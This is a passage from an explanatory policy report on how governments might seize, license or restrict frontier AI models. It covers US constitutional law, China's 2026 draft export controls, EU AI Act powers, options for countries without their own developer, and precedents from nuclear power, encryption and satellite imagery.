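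Anthropic estimated that the full set of restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation, it described the financial risk to one company as "relatively contained", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic then raised a record sum on the stock market while still under the designation. Exclusion from government work seems to put little pressure on a developer with many private customers, though it could ruin a smaller one that sells mostly to the military.

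### Seizure without a statute

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The steel companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman within two months in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Two statutes at the time, one of them the Defense Production Act, allowed seizures, but the government admitted that it hadn't met their conditions. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution.

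Later courts have mostly followed Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. Jackson thought that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised his action and weakest when he acts against its will. When Congress has said nothing, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the result depends on the circumstances.

If a president ordered a developer to give the NSA a copy of its weights and to stop training until further notice, the developer's chances in court would depend on what Congress had done.

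If Congress passed a statute letting the president take copies of models with certain dangerous skills and suspend further training, a court would presume that an order under it was valid. The developer could still argue that its model didn't have those skills or that officials had skipped a required step, but it would probably have to hand over the weights while the court decided. It could sue for compensation afterwards.

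**Congress has neither authorized nor forbidden the action.** The president relies on his duty to defend the country. If the model had just been used to attack hospitals, a judge might allow a stop of a few days while officials investigated. An indefinite stop would be harder to defend, because Congress would have had time to pass a law. The case for demanding the weights would be weaker still, since that looks much more like Truman's seizure of the steel mills, which the Supreme Court struck down.

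**Congress has set a different procedure.** A statute lets officials stop training for 30 days and requires a court's approval for a longer stop or for access to the weights. A presidential order that ignored these limits would almost certainly fail. To defend it, the president would have to show that the Constitution gave him a power Congress couldn't restrict. There are few such powers, such as the power to recognise foreign governments.

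Congress's position in late 2026 is probably somewhere between silence and opposition. A developer could point out that Congress once gave the president power to requisition property and let that power expire. The steel companies had a similar argument, because in 1947 Congress had rejected a proposal to allow seizures in labour disputes. The statement in the June executive order that it creates no mandatory licensing wouldn't help a developer much, since a president can replace his own order.

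Anthropic cited *Youngstown* against the February ban and lost on that point. Lin held that the company had not shown that the president clearly lacked constitutional authority to tell agencies to stop using its products. A claim that he had exceeded a statute was not enough to make it a constitutional case. *Youngstown* is therefore more useful to a company whose property the government takes than to one whose products it stops buying.

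Timing may matter more than any of this. A court can let a developer resume training, but it can't easily undo the transfer of weights to the NSA. It could order the agency to delete its copies, but the developer would have no good way to check. A developer that meant to resist would need an emergency ruling before the deadline, and in June Anthropic had 90 minutes.

### Whether the First Amendment protects weights

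Developers would also argue that publishing a model is speech. The main precedents come from disputes over encryption programs in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption method and its source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The government told him he needed an export licence. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel held, by two votes to one, that the source code was expression and that the licensing system was an unlawful "prior restraint", a rule that stops speech before it happens. The panel found that the system gave officials too much discretion and gave applicants no firm deadline or adequate review in court.

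This ruling is weaker than people often assume because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the judges decided again. *Junger v. Daley* (2000), from the Sixth Circuit, still stands. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the judges said a program's function also matters when the government wants to restrict it, and they returned the case to a lower court without deciding whether the licensing rule was lawful.

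Weights are a harder case because nobody writes them and hardly anyone can read them. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that they work mainly as instructions for a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) predicts protection for a model's algorithms but not its weights. An article in Lawfare argues for protecting weights because developers build language models from human expression and the models produce more of it. On that view, a restriction would have to pass strict scrutiny, the test that laws most often fail.

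Rozenshtein's argument seems stronger for the weights file itself. When Amazon published Ergo, it shared a very useful tool, but a programmer would learn nothing from reading the file's 1.1 trillion numbers. The difference isn't absolute, because safety researchers study weights to find out how models work. A ban that stopped them from sharing their findings would restrict ideas even if the weights alone were not speech.

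Whether the First Amendment protects a model's answers is a separate question, and commentators disagree about it. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that it does, both because Americans have a right to receive information from any source and because developers make editorial choices when they select training data and set guardrails. Salib, a law professor, replies that an AI's answer isn't a message from any person. He would give it the weaker protection that courts give to things that help people speak, such as loudspeakers. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* also doubts that the answers are anyone's speech, but accepts that some AI laws could still be unconstitutional.

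Whether a court upheld a restriction on a model would depend largely on why the government imposed it. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that made TikTok's Chinese owner sell the app or lose its American users. The judges accepted Congress's concern about data collection and applied a less demanding test than strict scrutiny. A rule about whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon might well pass that test, but a rule against models that criticised the president would fail. Developers also keep their own right to speak, whatever the legal status of model weights, which is why Anthropic could win a free-speech claim without asking the court to decide whether Claude was speech.

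To deal with this uncertainty, Vagle proposes that any system for licensing weights include First Amendment protections from the start, even though courts might decide that weights aren't speech. The usual model for such protections is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. Under *Freedman*, officials may block publication only briefly before a court considers the matter, and they must start the court case themselves and prove that the restriction is justified. The court must also decide quickly.

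These rules would restrict the government only slightly. Officials could still stop a model if they had 30 days to examine it and then persuaded a judge that it was dangerous. Without the rules, developers might obey a licensing system for years before a court ruled that model weights were speech and struck the whole system down.

### What a lasting law would have to define

Vague statutes give officials freedom in an emergency but are a weak basis for a permanent system. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency uses a power of great economic importance. Since 2024 judges have stopped deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law. Congress would therefore have to answer several questions directly in any act to license frontier models.

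Congress would have to decide which models the act covers. With a compute threshold, developers know before training whether the law applies, but more models fall below the threshold each year as training becomes more efficient. A test of dangerous skills stays relevant, but developers learn the result only after training. The act could use both, requiring developers to notify officials based on the compute threshold and restricting models based on the skills test. It should also limit how far an agency can lower the compute threshold, since a large cut would bring in developers that Congress might never have meant to regulate.

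The standard for granting a licence is harder to write than the list of models that need one. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* offers three templates. Aviation officials certify an aircraft design before airlines can use it, drug regulators approve a medicine in stages, and nuclear regulators require plants to prevent accidents. The drug system seems closest to what developers already do when they give a model to a few vetted organisations before the public. But a drug company tests a medicine for a particular disease, while a general model has countless uses. If a law required developers to prove a model "safe", officials could refuse every application. They would have less discretion if the law named the skills that mattered and said how much extra help the model would have to give an attacker before they could refuse a licence.

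The time limits on review determine how much of a developer's lead it uses up. If officials get 30 days and a court gets another 30, a developer with a lead of four to eight months would lose between a quarter and a half of it. The act should also specify what happens when officials miss the deadline. If the model is then approved by default, an understaffed agency will let dangerous models through, but if it is refused by default, the agency can stop a model without giving a reason.

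Anthropic's two lawsuits show why a statute should send all challenges to one court. The company won in California and lost in Washington over closely related orders, and contractors had to work out which ruling affected them. The court would also have to handle secret evidence, perhaps by showing it to lawyers with security clearances, because a developer can't answer an accusation that its lawyers haven't seen.

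Congress could require compensation when officials take a copy of the weights, and specify whether a long pause also requires it. It could also set a formula for the amount. The formula couldn't provide less than the Fifth Amendment requires, but it would spare both sides years of argument over what an unreleased model is worth.

Published weights need separate rules because many people may already hold a copy. A ban on possession would make everyone who had downloaded Ergo an offender. A law that applied only to the original publisher would not cover someone who fine-tuned Ergo until it gained a dangerous skill and then published the result. Congress could exempt existing copies and require a licence for new versions above the skills threshold.

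The bills before Congress after the November elections would settle only some of these questions. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, comes closest to requiring a licence. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to join an Energy Department testing programme before release and give the department their weights on request. Violations would carry penalties of at least $1 million a day. The AI Kill Switch Act and the AI Incident Reporting Act concern shutdowns and reports, so neither would require a licence in advance.

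A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The Cairo Review takes this as an early sign of contingency planning. The draft would provide very little legal basis for a takeover, because a study of possible measures doesn't authorise any of them. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it hasn't passed by then.

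## China, and the states without a frontier developer

China has at least nine companies that train large language models, among them Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and Moonshot, and the state has neither merged them nor chosen one to lead. Officials direct these companies mainly by requiring them to get permission before they launch a service in China or come under foreign ownership. The companies may soon also need permission to export their best technology.

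Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the cyberspace regulator before offering a generative AI service to the Chinese public. The regulator had registered more than 300 services by the end of 2024, so the requirement hasn't kept the number of suppliers small. The requirement also gave officials little control over weights that a developer published for the rest of the world to download.

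Beijing scrutinizes foreign ownership much more closely. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese maker of AI agents that had moved to Singapore. The state planning agency led a security review, and the deal was reversed, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Global Times' *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management* gives the official grievance behind such reviews: American limits on investment in China have led some US funds to demand that Chinese companies relocate, and one leading AI video company closed its Shenzhen entity and moved its whole team to the United States. After the Manus reversal, founders can't count on a move to Singapore to avoid Beijing's scrutiny, and they probably have fewer potential buyers.

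### The October 2026 draft

On 16 October China's Commerce Ministry and Science Ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them concerning AI, to a catalogue of exports that the state bans or licenses. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) counts six proposed bans and 17 licence requirements among the 23 AI technologies.

The catalogue has affected an American deal before. In August 2020 the ministry added personalised recommendation technology to it while President Trump was forcing ByteDance to sell TikTok's US operations. Exporters of restricted technology needed an initial permit before they could negotiate, according to Taipei Times' *China to curb some AI tech exports* (2020).

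The proposed bans cover AI that writes malicious code and evades detection well enough to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. They also cover models trained on China's most sensitive "core data", according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). AI that helps people find software vulnerabilities would need a licence, and so would the weights, source code and design of a large model that meets any one of three tests:

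- its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP
- it has at least two trillion weights
- its capability is "global leading", which the draft defines as a place in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or training efficiency

In October, no released Chinese model was thought to meet the first test. The largest Chinese training runs used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Epoch AI estimates cited by ChinaTalk. If those runs grew fourfold a year, the largest would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 14 months. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, already had two trillion weights, and Alibaba plans models with five to ten trillion, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). A developer could avoid this test by building a slightly smaller model.

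The top-ten test is harder to avoid, and it doesn't go out of date the way a fixed compute threshold does. Akin notes that it applies at the time of export, so a developer could wait until ten better models existed and then export without a licence. But the draft doesn't name a ranking body, and rankings disagree. A cheap model could be covered just because many people use it.

The ministry's answers to reporters, which the Chinese site IT Home reproduced, are more permissive than the list of technologies suggests. The ministry distinguishes between letting foreigners use a model and moving the model itself out of China. The table applies those answers to a model on the restricted list but not the banned one.

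| What the developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Answers foreign users' requests over a network | No licence |
| Runs the model on its own servers abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence |
| Installs the model on a foreign company's servers | Ordinary licence |
| Published the weights before the rule | No licence |

The June order against Anthropic cut off hosted access, whereas the Chinese draft would leave hosted access alone and require a licence to transfer weights. Foreign customers would keep hosted access, which a developer can end at any time, and officials would gain a say over transfers of weights, which nobody can take back. This may be a side effect, since ChinaTalk thinks the controls on frontier models mainly protect intellectual property.

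How much say officials gain depends on what "automatic" means. The ministry describes it roughly as "report it and export it". Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, points out that China has no procedure yet for automatic licences on technology. Automatic licences for imported goods usually take ten working days, a delay that would hardly matter to Moonshot. But in 2025 the ministry badly disrupted the world's supply of rare earths by issuing ordinary licences slowly. Colville expects the ministry to monitor open releases for now, and notes that it could later use the same mechanism to delay or block them.

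The draft is also vague about what it covers. Four days after the draft appeared, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, a system that makes models cheaper to run. Colville thinks DeepInfer could count as restricted technology because it supports a DeepSeek model that was then the most used on OpenRouter. According to ChinaTalk, companies have a reason to rush such releases, because the draft exempts anything already public.

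One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies, including exports already under way. The National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) lists minority investments among the questions that the registration rule leaves open. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open releases and overseas licensing, according to an account linked to state television and cited in *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). The public could comment on the draft until 15 November, and Akin still described the bans and licences as a proposal on 20 November.

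### What Chinese developers already hold back

Chinese developers began releasing less before any ban existed. Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg in November that Tencent had reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release and Moonshot had done much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its newest Qwen flagship without the weights.

The draft gives developers a good reason to remove these skills. The automatic licence is only for restricted technology, so a model good enough at writing malicious code to fall under the ban would not qualify. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out only 19 days after the draft, but Moonshot may have known what the draft would say, since the ministry says it consulted the main companies beforehand.

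Some of this might have happened without state pressure. CrowdStrike, a security company, said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, and no developer wants that publicity. Alibaba also has a commercial reason to keep its best model closed, because other firms then can't sell access to it. It kept Qwen2.5-Max closed in early 2025, long before the draft. The decision on the new flagship is therefore weak evidence of state pressure, and the cuts to cyber functions are somewhat better evidence.

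Leaving hacking material out of a model's training should protect better than training the model to refuse. Fine-tuning can remove a refusal fairly cheaply, but someone would have to teach the model a skill it lacks. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that leaving the material out was a good balance of cost and effect but "not perfect". Even without that material, a model that is good at ordinary programming knows much of what an attacker needs.

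### When one producer restricts, and when both do

Which models a buyer in India or France can get depends on the governments of the United States and China. In the table below, "restricts" means that the United States bars foreigners from using its newest models, or that China stops its developers from publishing their newest weights.

| | China does not restrict | China restricts |
|---|---|---|
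| **United States does not restrict** | The newest American models by hosted access, and Chinese weights a few months behind them | The newest American models by hosted access, the newest Chinese ones by hosted access only, and older weights |
| **United States restricts** | The newest Chinese weights, and older American models | Older weights, Chinese hosted access while Beijing allows it, and models from other countries |

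In early December 2026, most buyers were in the top left cell. Users of Fable 5 were in the bottom left cell for 18 days in June. If Beijing adopted the draft and then refused licences for open releases, buyers would move to the right column.

When the United States or China restricts foreign access to its models, customers move to the other country's. Suppose, for illustration, that foreign buyers spend $8 billion a year on American models and $2 billion on Chinese ones. If the United States shuts them out and three-quarters of the American sales move to Chinese suppliers, Chinese sales rise to $8 billion. Many buyers would download Chinese weights for free instead, but they would still build their products on Chinese models and might not switch back when the restriction ended.

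*How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes the worry among Indian companies that use DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models and don't know which future releases they will be able to download. An Indian company that wants weights of its own could turn to Amazon's Ergo or to the open models that Nvidia is promoting with other developers.

If the United States and China both restricted model releases, buyers elsewhere would have far less choice. Mistral in France and MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi would still publish models, but MBZUAI's best model scores well below the leading Chinese open-weight models. Developers in other countries also learn from American and Chinese releases, so their progress would probably slow.

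Restrictions by both states may not last long, however, because the first to relax them would win most of the customers that both had turned away. Each government would be tempted to relax its own while wanting the other to keep its restrictions in place. The temptation is strongest for ordinary skills such as programming and translation, and weaker for cyberattack, since a state that sold that skill abroad might become a target.

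### What a country without a frontier developer can do

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, treat the June shutdown as proof that a foreign government can withdraw access to frontier AI within days, even from its allies. They are academics at the University of Surrey in Britain, and their worry is similar to President Macron's complaint that the United States could cut off access. British customers lost access to Fable 5 even though Britain's AISI had helped to test it.

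They recommend combining several measures because they think only a handful of countries could build a full AI industry. One measure is for a country to run models in its own data centres. This protects the country only if it also holds the models' weights, because a British data centre that passes requests on to Anthropic becomes useless if Anthropic stops serving them. At the rental price used earlier, one copy of Kimi K3 costs about $700,000 a year to run. A health service that needed 200 copies would pay about $140 million a year for 8,000 chips. Many governments could afford that, but most would have to buy the chips from American companies.

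A cheaper precaution is to keep a recent open-weight model ready as a fallback. Staff would have to test it on real work before an emergency, since software written for one model often works badly with another. Woodward and Rogoyski find this fallback more capable than people assume, but also more vulnerable to political decisions. The US government has discussed sanctions on some Chinese developers, and the Chinese government may stop new releases.

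Funding a national developer is much harder. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI, and Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of the leading edge multiplies by two to three and a half each year. At that rate, a country that matched a $1 billion training run today would need between $8 billion and $43 billion to match the frontier in three years. Several countries could pool their money, another measure in the paper, but they would have to agree on who controls the result.

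A national developer well behind the frontier could still be useful. While China keeps publishing open-weight models, such a developer mostly produces what its country could download for free. If both producers restricted access to their models, it might be the country's only source of new ones, and the country would already have people who knew how to train them. A government could get part of that benefit for much less money by paying a team to adapt foreign open-weight models and to start pre-training only if the supply of weights stopped.

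The remaining option is to negotiate guaranteed access. Some countries have something to trade for it. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines used to print the most advanced chips. For its part, China's Commerce Ministry promises easier technology exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. An American guarantee would have to bind the government as well as the developer, because foreign customers had no contractual remedy when Anthropic obeyed a government order in June.

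### The European Union's power to keep a model out

The European Union has no developer at the very top of the frontier, but it can decide whether a developer may sell there. Its AI Act applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules. It can demand documents and test a model itself or through outside experts. It can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

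The act's strictest duties apply to models it presumes to carry "systemic risk", including any trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The threshold in the Chinese draft is ten times as high. The largest Chinese models, trained with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, are therefore above the European threshold but below the Chinese one.

This power is strong against a hosted model from a company that wants European customers. The Commission could require Anthropic to stop selling a model in Europe even though the Commission has no authority over what Anthropic does in California. The power is much weaker against published weights, because Moonshot could withdraw a Kimi model from sale while thousands of copies kept running on European servers.

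The Commission also can't use the act to make anyone supply a model. If Washington cut Europeans off from a model again, threatening to ban that model would achieve nothing. Officials could threaten American companies' other business in Europe, but the act ties its penalties to breaches and risks, so a developer punished over a trade dispute would have a good case in the EU's Court of Justice. Europe's regulators can reduce what is available in any cell of the table above, but Europe would need chips, money or a deal to add to it.

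### Whether control is worth having without an agreement

Some critics think national control is futile unless the United States and China agree on it, because either country will soon supply what the other withholds. They are right if the aim is to keep a capability from the public permanently. Most measurements put the best open-weight models four to eight months behind the frontier, and many of those models are Chinese.

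A temporary lead can still be valuable if people use the time. Suppose that every two months, software companies and their customers fix half of the remaining flaws that a new model could exploit. After six months, an eighth of the flaws are left. If a rival publishes an equally capable model after two months, half are still there by then. Real organisations may be slower than this, and Woodward and Rogoyski warn that frontier models may already be finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them. They add that most successful break-ins still rely on basic failings such as default passwords, which delaying a model's release will not fix.

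The July test of Kimi K3 by the British and American institutes gives evidence for both sides. The testers gave models 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The best closed models gained full control, meaning they could run any code, on about 20. Kimi K3 did so on none, three months after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. But in a simulated attack on a weakly defended company network, Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. The American lead was therefore large on the hardest skill and already shrinking on a more ordinary one. The testers had turned off the closed models' outer safeguards, so the public would have got less from them.

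China's position is different because it is behind the United States. If Beijing alone stopped the release of new open weights, foreigners could still use better American models. An attacker who wanted a private copy without safeguards would lose something, since Anthropic doesn't offer one, but only to the extent that Chinese open-weight models were better than American open-weight models.

After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. In October, the Associated Press reported that both sides had made progress (*China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, Boston 25 News). Such a channel could stop one country from mistaking an AI accident for an attack, but it doesn't commit either country to withholding a model.

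A narrow agreement on published weights looks more achievable than a general one. Each government could promise to stop its developers from publishing models that can carry out serious cyberattacks. Both already have reasons to do this, as the draft ban and Anthropic's limits on Mythos show. Each could check the other's promise by downloading and testing new models, which is far easier than finding a secret training run. The British and American institutes published their results on Kimi K3 a week after Moonshot announced it. But a dangerous model can't be recalled once it has been published, so the promise would depend on each side fearing that the other would start publishing too. The agreement also wouldn't cover models that either state trained in secret for its own military.

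Without such an agreement, the United States can still gain from a lead of several months, but how much it gains depends on whom it lets use the model during that time. When Commerce began restoring Mythos 5 in June, it started with American organisations. A hospital in Toronto that runs the same software as one in Chicago would then have to wait for others to find and fix the software's flaws, and might face attackers with a comparable Chinese model half a year later.

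## Nuclear power, encryption and satellite images as precedents

The US government has tried before to control technologies that private companies wanted to sell. It made nuclear energy a state monopoly in 1946, treated exports of encryption software like exports of weapons until 1996, and lets private companies run imaging satellites only under licence. It loosened all of these controls after other countries caught up or seemed about to. How much control it kept depended largely on whether people could copy the technology.

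### Nuclear power

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made a new Atomic Energy Commission the owner of all fissionable material (uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and of every plant that could make enough of it for a weapon. The Commission had to compensate anyone who already held such material or lawfully made it in private research. Companies could run the Commission's plants as contractors.

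The Act allowed licences for commercial uses of atomic energy and required the Commission to refuse any that would foster a private monopoly. But a licence couldn't cover an activity that produced fissionable material as a by-product. Reactors that burn uranium also make plutonium, so this condition ruled out private nuclear power stations in practice. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), an official history, calls the result "a virtual Government monopoly".

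The monopoly didn't keep other countries out for long. The Act stopped exchanges of information about industrial uses with every other nation, including Britain, whose scientists had helped build the wartime bomb. The Soviet Union, with help from spies, tested a bomb in 1949, and Britain tested one in 1952. By 1953 Thomas Murray, a member of the Commission, was warning of a "nuclear power race" that the Soviet Union might win. Forecasts showed no urgent need for nuclear electricity, and Walker and Wellock think Congress changed the law mainly to protect American leadership and prestige.

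In 1954 the U.S. Congress let private companies own reactors under licence, but they had to borrow the fuel from the government, which still owned it. The government could take the fuel back, and could supply it only on terms that prevented the user from building a weapon. Ten years later Congress let companies own the fuel too. Under Section 20 of that law, which CustomsMobile reprints, private ownership doesn't diminish the government's existing powers to regulate nuclear materials and plants. Between 1946 and 1964 the government gave up its monopoly of ownership but kept most of its control.

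Permission alone didn't create a market, so in January 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission offered to do research for the companies in its laboratories, pay for some of their own research, and waive its fuel-lending charges for seven years. By August, five companies or groups of companies had announced plans for reactors, two of them without government help. Some Democrats in Congress thought this was too slow and wanted the government to build six pilot plants itself, but their bill narrowly failed in 1956.

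The Commission licensed reactors in two steps. A company could start building if its plans gave "reasonable assurance" of safety, and it needed another licence before loading fuel. This resembles a system in which officials approve an AI training run and then decide separately about release. Licensing in two steps let the Commission postpone questions that nobody could answer yet, but by the second step the company had already spent its money, which made refusal harder.

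The Commission also had a conflict of interest, because it promoted the industry it regulated. In 1956 a group led by Detroit Edison applied to build an experimental reactor on Lake Erie, and the Commission granted a permit despite the reservations of its own panel of outside safety experts. Labour unions sued, but the Supreme Court upheld the permit in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union of Electrical Workers* (1961). Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966. Congress moved regulation to a separate agency in 1974. A body that ran a national AI developer and also licensed that developer's private rivals would have a worse conflict, because it would gain whenever it refused a rival a licence.

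Control outlasted ownership partly because inspectors can count nuclear material. They treat 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough for a bomb. Natural uranium is only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, so an enrichment plant needs about six tonnes of natural uranium to produce that much at weapons grade. Each additional bomb requires the same amount again, but Ergo can be copied onto another hard drive.

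### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. After the Second World War the United States classed all encryption products as munitions. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) explains that an exporter needed a licence naming the customer, and that officials could refuse it even if the customer could easily buy the same thing elsewhere. (Diffie and Landau both opposed the controls, and Diffie helped to invent the cryptography that secures internet commerce.) The rules for civilian goods were less strict. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) notes that Congress had recommended since 1969 that officials consider whether those goods were available abroad.

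The government also wanted power over encryption research. The NSA hoped that an expert committee would recommend legal limits on publication, but the committee proposed only that researchers voluntarily show the NSA their papers. Officials relied instead on export controls, which limited the encryption sold at home as well as abroad. Americans could lawfully use any encryption they liked, but a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and making a second, stronger version for the home market was expensive. Many companies therefore sold the weaker export version to everyone.

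Officials first tried to use key length to separate harmless products from dangerous ones. Each extra bit doubles the work of trying every possible key. In 1992 the NSA agreed to quick approval for certain products with keys of up to 40 bits. Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer could then break such a key in about a month. The same computer would have needed 65,536 times as long, or nearly 5,500 years, to break a 56-bit key. But computers improved, and in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, broke a 56-bit key in under three days with a machine that cost less than $250,000. A fixed limit on key length went out of date much as a fixed compute threshold does.

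Published code weakened the controls further. In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy, a free email program with keys much longer than the export rules allowed. People soon copied it abroad. A federal grand jury investigated Zimmermann for more than a year before the case was dropped. MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could easily read, and the government didn't try to stop it. Officials still claimed power over the same code in electronic form, and Bernstein and Junger challenged that claim in court.

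The government also offered its own product. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) announced a voluntary programme to protect telephone calls while "meeting the legitimate needs of law enforcement". The programme centred on the Clipper chip, which used a strong 80-bit key but left a copy of that key, split in two, with federal agencies. The concern was reasonable, because terrorists and drug dealers could use the same encryption as businesses, as the White House's *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994) pointed out. But criminals had no reason to choose Clipper when other products kept no spare key, and neither did a foreign bank. Although the government adopted Clipper as a standard, hardly anyone bought it.

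American allies had already begun to diverge from US policy. In 1991 COCOM, the group through which Western countries coordinated their Cold War export limits, decided to allow exports of mass-market encryption software, according to Koops's *Crypto Law Survey*. The United States kept its own rules. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) found development spreading to more countries. It covered 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, according to *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016), which itself found only 546 foreign products. The two surveys probably counted differently, but by either count foreign customers had plenty of choice.

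The president moved most civilian encryption from the munitions list to Commerce Department control in November 1996, but the White House's *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996) said that exports could harm national security even where comparable foreign products existed. It also kept judges from reviewing whether such products were available abroad, because the evidence might be classified. The order controlled encryption software based on what it could do and told officials not to treat it as "technology". Commerce used that category for Fable 5 thirty years later, under a newer statute.

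The limits then fell quickly. The table, based on the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, lists the main steps for sales to an ordinary foreign business outside embargoed countries. "Key recovery" means a way for the authorities to obtain a spare key.

| Date | What an American company could export |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Approved products with keys of up to 40 bits |
| Late 1996 | 56-bit keys, if the company agreed to develop key recovery within two years |
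| 1998 | 56-bit keys after one review, with no such promise |
| January 2000 | Keys of any length after one review |

Foreign competition was only part of the reason the United States loosened its controls on encryption exports. Diffie and Landau also credit the growth of the internet, free software written by people in many countries, the threat of losing in court, and the military's wish to buy cheaper commercial products. A bill to loosen the controls was heading for the House floor in 1999 when the administration announced that it would change the rules itself. The effect of competition is clearest in the last step. The European Union ended controls on encryption exports among its members and close partners in June 2000, and the United States announced similar changes for the same countries a month later.

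The government still reviewed encryption products before sale, required reports afterwards, and kept licence requirements for strong encryption going to foreign governments and militaries, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001). Someone who published source code on the web only had to notify the bureau. China's proposed automatic licence for publishing model weights is similar to that rule.

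Diffie and Landau opposed the old export controls on encryption, but they say the policy worked for forty of its fifty years. The controls were meant to keep strong encryption from foreigners, but they also left Americans less secure long after their repeal. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many websites into using the weak "export-grade" keys of the 1990s, which the sites' software still supported.

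### Satellite images

The Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992 lets American companies run private imaging satellites if they get a licence from the Commerce Department. Licensed companies must operate in a way that preserves national security and must offer any government unprocessed images of its own territory on reasonable terms. The department has 120 days to decide on an application.

By the early 1990s, foreign sellers offered sharper images than the US government's Landsat satellites, which showed details about 30 metres across. France's SPOT satellite had sold 10-metre images since 1986, and in the early 1990s Russian organisations began selling images from their spy satellites at about 2 metres. In 1994 President Clinton allowed American companies to build satellites that could show 1-metre details, but let the government restrict their images in a crisis, a power known as shutter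 control. The first of these satellites to work, Ikonos, went into orbit in 1999.

Officials could easily set a limit on resolution because this single number is a good guide to what an image shows. A car covers about 8 square metres, so it takes up two pixels in a 2-metre image, 8 at 1 metre and about 130 at 25 centimetres. An analyst might only be able to guess that two pixels were a vehicle, but could probably tell a lorry from a car with 130. In 2014 the Commerce Department lowered the limit on commercial sales from 50 to 25 centimetres, after the American company DigitalGlobe argued that foreign competitors were catching up.

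The government adjusted some limits much more slowly. A 1996 law stops American companies from selling images of Israel that are more detailed than those available from other commercial sources. Officials set that limit at 2 metres and kept it there until 2020, although French satellites launched from 2011 onwards sold much sharper images. American companies lost sales as a result, while the outdated limit gave Israel little protection.

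A 2020 rule made the conditions on every licence depend on what competitors sell. If foreign companies already sell much the same images, the American company faces few conditions. If only other American companies sell them, it must also obey orders in a crisis to stop taking or selling certain images. If nobody sells them, officials can add temporary conditions, usually for one year and at most three. In 2023 the department lifted dozens of these conditions. A company with a new kind of satellite can therefore plan for the date when its restrictions should end, which Anthropic couldn't do in June 2026.

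The US government has also controlled satellite images by buying them. After it attacked Afghanistan in 2001, it bought exclusive rights to Ikonos images of the area for about two months, at roughly $2 million a month, instead of using shutter control, so the company was paid and had no order to challenge. In March 2025 the government suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images that the United States was buying for its partners. Ukraine could still look for other suppliers, but it could not make the United States restore the service.

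### How the precedents compare with AI

The table compares the three older technologies with the three parts of AI that governments have tried to control. "Visibility of use" means how easily officials can see who is using the technology and for what.

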